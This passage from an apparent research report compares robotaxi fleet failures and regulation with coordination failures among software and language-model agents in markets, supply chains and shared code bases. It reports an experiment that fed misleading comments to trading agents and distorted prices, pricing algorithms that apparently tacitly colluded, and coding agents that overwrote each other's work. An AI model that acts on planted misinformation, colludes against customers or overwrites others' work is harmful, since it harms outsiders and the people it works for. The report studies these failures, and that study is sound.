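A state law, AB 1777, addresses some of these problems. From 1 July 2026, it requires operators to connect emergency services to a human within 30 seconds, compared with the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold. Updated rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), reproduced by Sierra Daily News, let local emergency officials close an area to automated vehicles, which means cars inside must leave and no more may enter. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require operators to report more data.

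The Fourth of July gridlock came three days after the 30-second requirement took effect. San Francisco's mayor then asked the state for further standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

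The toughest action came from the DMV, which barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. A video of another incident, on Highway 280, shows a Waymo trying to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and no cars collided near the construction site.

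Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California restriction stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports.

On 20 November Waymo also issued a recall, which it is carrying out through a software update. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

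China suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months after the Wuhan failure and resumed them in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A draft mandatory national standard, described in the commentary on Wuhan, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

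These measures work at different levels:

| Measure | What it addresses | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency no-go zones | Robotaxis in the way at an emergency | Every company's fleet |
| 30-second phone response | Overloaded support for emergency services | One company's fleet |
| California freeway restriction | Cars that enter closures or pass police | Single-vehicle fault, applied to the whole fleet |
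| November recall | Closed lanes and hand-directed traffic | Single vehicle |
| Draft Chinese standard | Cars that cannot cope without remote help | Single vehicle, but removes a shared dependency |

A single-vehicle fault can still affect a whole fleet, because every car runs the same software. The three cars on Highway 101, for example, made the same mistake at the same closure. Fixing such faults can also reduce the workload of remote staff. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, so cars that can follow officers' hand signals should need less remote help in the next outage.

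None of the published descriptions of these measures mentions a limit on how long requests may wait, a test in which hundreds of cars need help at once, or a test of different companies' cars together. The last omission is similar to the apparent lack of a string-stability requirement in the international cruise control standard.

### Stoppages compared with miles driven

These failures are rare relative to the distance robotaxis cover. Alvarez cites Waymo data covering 271 million miles, over which Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The 1,593 stoppages in the power cut amount to one per 170,000 of those miles. The 100 cars that stopped in Wuhan amount to one per 2.4 million km of Apollo Go's fully driverless travel, which had passed 240 million km by mid-2026.

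Waymo customers in California requested 3.9 million trips in the last quarter of 2025, and the company completed 95.5 per cent of them, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Waymo therefore had one power-cut stoppage for every 2,300 trips it completed that quarter. The same reports imply about 260 collisions in the quarter. The stoppages, which all happened on one day, outnumbered those collisions by about six to one, although most did far less harm than a crash.

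Averages like these work for crashes, which mostly happen separately, but they are a poor measure of common-mode failures because they leave out timing. Spread evenly over a year, 1,593 stoppages would be about four a day, which would barely disrupt a city. The share of a fleet that stops at the same time, and how long it stays stopped, would better measure the danger to emergency services, but Waymo has not released the data needed to calculate this.

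## Which findings carry over to other AI agents that share infrastructure

Robotaxis are not the only AI agents that depend on things their owners do not control. Companies also use agents built on language models to order stock, trade and write software, often alongside agents from other companies. The traffic mechanisms do not need roads. Each has a condition that software can meet:

| Mechanism in traffic | Condition among software agents | Possible example |
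|---|---|---|
| A disturbance grows along a line | Each agent responds mainly to its neighbour's output and exaggerates changes | Orders passing up a supply chain |
| Reactions add up | Many agents respond to the same signal, and their responses change it | Traders watching one price |
| Learning goes out of date | Agents change things faster than the others can relearn or check | Two agents editing the same code |
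| Conventions clash | Several rules would work, and agents must act before agreeing on one | Two programs that expect different data formats |
| Fleets share a dependency | Agents rely on the same model, data source or support staff | A false news feed that misleads every trader |
| Costs fall on others | An agent's owner gains from behaviour that harms other users | A fast sender that slows other people's downloads |

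Even two very simple programs can fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how two pricing bots on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011. As a hypothetical example, suppose one bot always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25 per cent more. Either rule is harmless against a competitor with a steady price, but together they multiply both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in each round. The factors multiply like gains along a line of cars, but the bots form a loop, so the growth repeats and a $100 book passes $24 million after 59 rounds.

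### How internet senders share a link

Separately designed controllers have shared internet links for decades. Every computer that sends data uses a congestion-control algorithm to decide how fast to send, and nobody assigns it a share of the link's capacity. When the senders together exceed that capacity, the excess data waits in a buffer, and the network discards whatever doesn't fit.

CUBIC, the default algorithm in Linux and macOS, speeds up until it loses data and then cuts back. Google's BBR instead estimates the link's capacity and the shortest round-trip time. It limits its data in flight to about twice the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), which is the amount the link can carry in one round trip.

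The size of the buffer determines which algorithm gets more of the link. According to *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness* (2019), several research groups found that CUBIC dominates the first version of BBR when the buffer holds more than about one BDP, and that BBR dominates when it holds less. *BBRv2+* (2021) explains why CUBIC dominates in larger buffers. CUBIC keeps adding data until the buffer is full, while BBR stops at about two BDP, and the sender with more data in flight gets more of the capacity. With a buffer of eight BDP, the link and buffer together hold nine, so BBR gets roughly two-ninths of the capacity, or 22 per cent. In a small buffer, BBR's excess data causes packet losses that make CUBIC cut back but not BBR.

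The mixture could also be unstable. *An Evaluation of BBR and its variants* (2019) describes tests in which two BBR senders shared a link with two CUBIC senders. BBR's sending rate oscillated, and the CUBIC senders lost much of their throughput.

Google's second version of BBR reacts to lost data and limits its data in flight more strictly. It shared capacity with CUBIC much more evenly when buffers were small, but CUBIC still got more when they were large. The third version searches for spare capacity more aggressively. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) concludes that the two revisions fixed the instability but not the unfairness.

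The third version also shows why testing an algorithm only against copies of itself is not enough. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), it shared links well with copies of itself in both small and large buffers, unlike the earlier versions. Against CUBIC and the older algorithm Reno, it was slightly less fair than the second version, although another study found the opposite for CUBIC. Google could test its revisions against CUBIC because CUBIC's code is public, but carmakers and most sellers of AI agents cannot test against their competitors' products in this way.

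### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and published their findings that September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account at length. It describes the following sequence:

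1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and outstanding offers to buy had fallen below 1 per cent of their level that morning.
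3. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.
4. Some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

The futures price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes and rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

The fund's program responded to volume and ignored price, so busy trading made it sell faster. Its own sales fed back only weakly, since 100 extra contracts sold raised the next minute's target by nine. But suppose other traders pass each contract among themselves $k$ times. Each sale then adds $1+k$ contracts to the volume, and the feedback factor becomes

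$$0.09\,(1+k)$$

This exceeds 1 once $k$ is above about 10, and selling then becomes self-reinforcing. Nobody could calculate this from the fund's program alone. The figure for $k$ is only an illustration, but volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude from records of individual trades that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Their programs often took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, so slower traders got a worse price. The crash is a well-documented failure of controllers whose makers had not coordinated. The programs' reactions added up, and some of the costs fell on other traders. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short trading pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, because a pause stops traders from racing one another while the imbalance lasts.

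*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats the crash as one example of "destabilising dynamics" and describes others. Learning agents can adapt to one another in repeating cycles, as automated bidders have done in auctions designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. A small change, such as adding a few agents, can shift a whole system into different behaviour. In simple games, chaos becomes more common as the number of learning agents grows, although the authors knew of no case involving the most advanced AI systems.

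There is also field evidence that programs can harm outsiders without any visible instability. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed. The algorithms had apparently learned not to undercut each other, so drivers paid more for petrol.

### Orders that grow along a supply chain

The closest software counterpart to a line of cars is a supply chain in which each company responds to orders from the next one down. Swings in orders can grow as they pass from company to company, which economists call the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025) measures this effect as the ratio of variability between neighbouring companies, which corresponds to gain in a line of cars.

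*MANGO Arena* (2026) put three language models in charge of companies in a simulated supply chain. The retailer's orders had 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand (about 2.6 to 5 times the standard deviation), and the amplification grew further up the chain. A standard restocking formula also amplified demand swings, giving the retailer's orders 6 to 7 times the variance of customer demand.

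The language models caused the swings mostly by ordering in batches. In one run, a retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although large orders saved no money. Customers had little reason to complain, because the chains met at least 94 per cent of demand in every game. A passenger in the first following car in a line of ACC cars also has little reason to complain, because the swings grow in the cars behind.

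Agents can also overreact by failing to count orders that have not yet arrived. If a retailer is 10 units short and delivery takes three weeks, an agent that makes this mistake orders 10 units a week for three weeks and ends up with 20 too many. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents make this mistake, as people do. Agents can even start swings in orders themselves, since *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that their orders may vary when demand and stock are the same.

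### Agents that react to the same information

Agents' reactions can add up without passing along a chain. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Agents on the less crowded side won a point and the others lost one. Some agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A short calculation shows why the better model's advantage should disappear as more agents use it. Suppose each weaker agent favours one side with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, and each stronger agent detects this and picks the other side with probability $q$. If stronger agents make up a share $f$ of the population, the sides balance when

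$$2\epsilon(1-f) = (2q-1)f$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, this happens at $f = 0.25$. Above that share, the stronger agents crowd the side they all expected to be empty.

The experiment roughly followed this pattern. A single stronger agent had a small, noisy advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the weaker agents. Giving each agent a private random number to help it act differently did not restore the advantage, because the agents' choices rarely followed the number. This was a small pilot with two models from one developer, so it is evidence about copies of the same model.

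Using different models does not necessarily prevent overcrowding. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran small, old language models from three families. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, varied agents that also learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than agents that flipped coins independently. With more room, they overloaded it less often.

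Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical, cheap software. The experiment supports this only weakly. When the resource had room for one agent, the most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds. If each agent had instead tried at random with a one-in-seven probability, overloads would occur in only 26 per cent of rounds. But that probability is based on the true capacity and the number of agents, and the agents in the experiment had neither figure. Telling agents the capacity might help more than making them identical.

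Mixing developers may also remove less shared error than a buyer would expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and studied the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. More capable models were more alike in this respect, and having the same developer made no significant difference. If these leftover parts have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average over $N$ agents is

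$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and adding more models could not bring the variance below 0.010. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a modest benefit from variety among smaller models. Agreement scores were 0.77 to 0.80 for pairs from the same family and 0.68 to 0.72 for pairs from different families.

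Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which language models traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models grew. They next gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline.

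This resembles the San Francisco power cut, where one event triggered the same rule in many cars. The test was extreme, however, because every comment told the agents to trade on the lower value and each market contained only one kind of language model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites more reassuring evidence from Federal Reserve experiments, in which language models followed the crowd less than people did.

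Agents can also exhaust a shared resource because each takes too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) simulated a fishery and found that groups running GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for all 12 months. Groups running GPT-4o-mini and several other models typically took more than 70 per cent of the fish in the first harvest and ran out within one or two months. The result shows that over-use depends on the model as well as on the incentives, although these are all older models and each group used only one.

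### Two agents in one code base

Programmers increasingly have their own coding agents, which may edit the same software at the same time. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a price service by keeping copies of recent prices. Another agent, which has no information about this change, adds a function that changes many prices directly in the database. Each change works alone. In the combined program, the function lowers a price in the database from 100 to 80, but customers still get the stored price of 100.

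To measure such failures, the researchers built tasks in which one agent's change altered a function that the other agent's code relied on. The combined changes failed in 105 of 108 runs. The researchers also tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework, and only one of 834 runs failed because the changes were combined. Human programmers had reviewed these changes and may have already removed the conflicts. These failures can therefore happen, but how often they happen in everyday work is unknown.

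Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested whether agents could avoid these failures. Each agent in a pair received a request from a different owner. Some pairs of requests conflicted, because each called for a different change to the same lines, although one careful solution could satisfy both. In the other pairs, the two pieces of code depended on each other. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the final program satisfied both owners:

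| How the agents worked | Claude Opus 4.8, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.8, dependent | Six other set-ups, conflicting | Six other set-ups, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent did both tasks | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| At the same time, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| At the same time, with free messaging | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
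| At the same time, with agreed checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| One after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |

One agent given both requests did far better than two agents working at the same time, so the agents were capable enough to do the work. In 58 per cent of the failures by pairs of Opus agents on conflicting requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two worked. Both agents in a pair ran the same model, so agents can fail in this way without being designed differently.

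### Whether agents can talk their way out

Unlike cars, software agents can explain what they plan to do, ask questions and renegotiate, which might eliminate the failures seen in traffic. They also rarely form a fixed line in which an engineer could measure each agent's gain.

Good messages help agents coordinate. When Xia and colleagues gave an agent a short description of the other agent's finished change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. But the researchers knew the complete change when they wrote these messages. Mediratta and colleagues' agents had to write their own while they worked, and messaging closed little of the gap. The best version of messaging raised Opus's success rate on conflicting requests from 16 to 32 per cent, at more than twice the computing cost of one agent doing both tasks. Agents read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out.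 Sometimes each agent left the other to merge the code.

Timing is part of the problem. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents work in seconds, so a warning often arrives after the other agent has written the conflicting code. The supply chain agents used their message board mostly to share their orders, stock and forecasts, yet the swings still grew. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* cites another study in which negotiation did reduce the bullwhip effect, so the kind of communication matters.

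The evidence on clashing conventions is more encouraging. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), models from different companies wrote programs to play cooperative games. The programs stayed compatible, and those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest together. Written conventions also helped. When Fable was given a description of the conventions that human Hanabi players use, its program scored 20.25 with a bot that followed them, close to the 21.05 the bot scored with a copy of itself.

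Other tests that group different models together have had mixed results. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tests teams of three with different roles. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) also uses Hanabi, and *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) has agents negotiate over shared resources.

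| Experiment | Copies of one model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| *GPTNT*, Claude Sonnet defusing the bomb | 39.1% success | 20.9% to 40.9%, depending on the partner |
| *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* | Baseline | Coordination 3.3 points lower on average |
| *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini | 14.9 and 11.3 points | In between |
| *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, conflicting goals, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% and 63.7% efficiency | 79.8% |

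Language models from different developers therefore usually avoid the collapse in teamwork that Hu and colleagues found among separately trained Hanabi agents. They are still most likely to clash when the choice is arbitrary and they have no time to discuss it, as when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro disagreed about which animal a light stood for.

The objection about fixed lines is also partly right, because the exact stability conditions for cruise control have no counterpart in a code base or a negotiation. But a supply chain is a line, and its amplification can be measured. Traders and coding agents don't have to form a line to interfere with each other, since a shared price or a shared file is enough.

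### Practices for deploying mixed agents

The most direct lesson is to test mixtures of agents before release. Agents from ten makers form 45 pairs. Each pair may need two tests, because *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 on a shared maze when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Conditions should vary too, since a BBR test with only one buffer size would have missed half the problem. Scoring can follow Xia and colleagues, who ran identical tests on each agent's work alone and on the combination, and counted only failures that appeared in the combination. Their first attempt used different tests and found many conflicts that were not real.

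Limits on reaction speed should apply to the agents' combined response. The two navigation services that were stable only alone became stable together when each scaled its response to its market share. Randomness also has to increase with the number of similar agents, because in Chong and colleagues' equations a fixed amount only postpones the point at which the stronger agents start to lose. Both measures therefore depend on information about the other agents. An emergency pause does not require knowing how many similar agents there are, and in 2010 a five-second pause was enough to stabilise the futures price.

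The best-supported remedy for agents that edit the same code is to stagger their work. Taking turns recovered most of the lost performance with almost no extra computation, but with 100 agents, each could have to wait for 99 others. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* proposes planning ahead so that tasks running at the same time do not overlap, then merging the changes in a suitable order. Handovers can also cause problems. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, agents that could see who had made earlier edits overwrote another agent's work in 30 per cent of handovers, compared with 15 per cent without that history. They often treated the other agent's edits as failed attempts at their own task.

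*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests staggering model updates, and limiting their size and frequency, in the most important systems. The evidence for this comes mainly from theory and simple learning agents. Staggering updates would at least prevent two makers from reacting to the same clash by swapping conventions at the same time.

Spare capacity for human help matters when one event can affect many agents. The evidence comes from the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut, since none of the language-model experiments measured human support. An agent's behavior while it waits matters just as much. A paused coding agent usually harms nobody unless it has locked a file that others need.

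Finally, somebody has to monitor the whole system, because the records of one agent or company can look normal while the group fails. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a shared log in which coding agents record the tasks they have claimed. The log shows conflicting edits and duplicated work, some of which never appear in the history of finished changes. One dataset of that history already contains more than 456,000 proposed changes from five coding agents.

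Such monitoring is easiest where one organisation runs the shared resource. Kirilenko and colleagues could analyse the 2010 crash because the exchange's records identified the account behind every trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' AI trading agents in a live market. A supply chain is harder to monitor than a market, because each company has records of only its own orders and may not want to share them.
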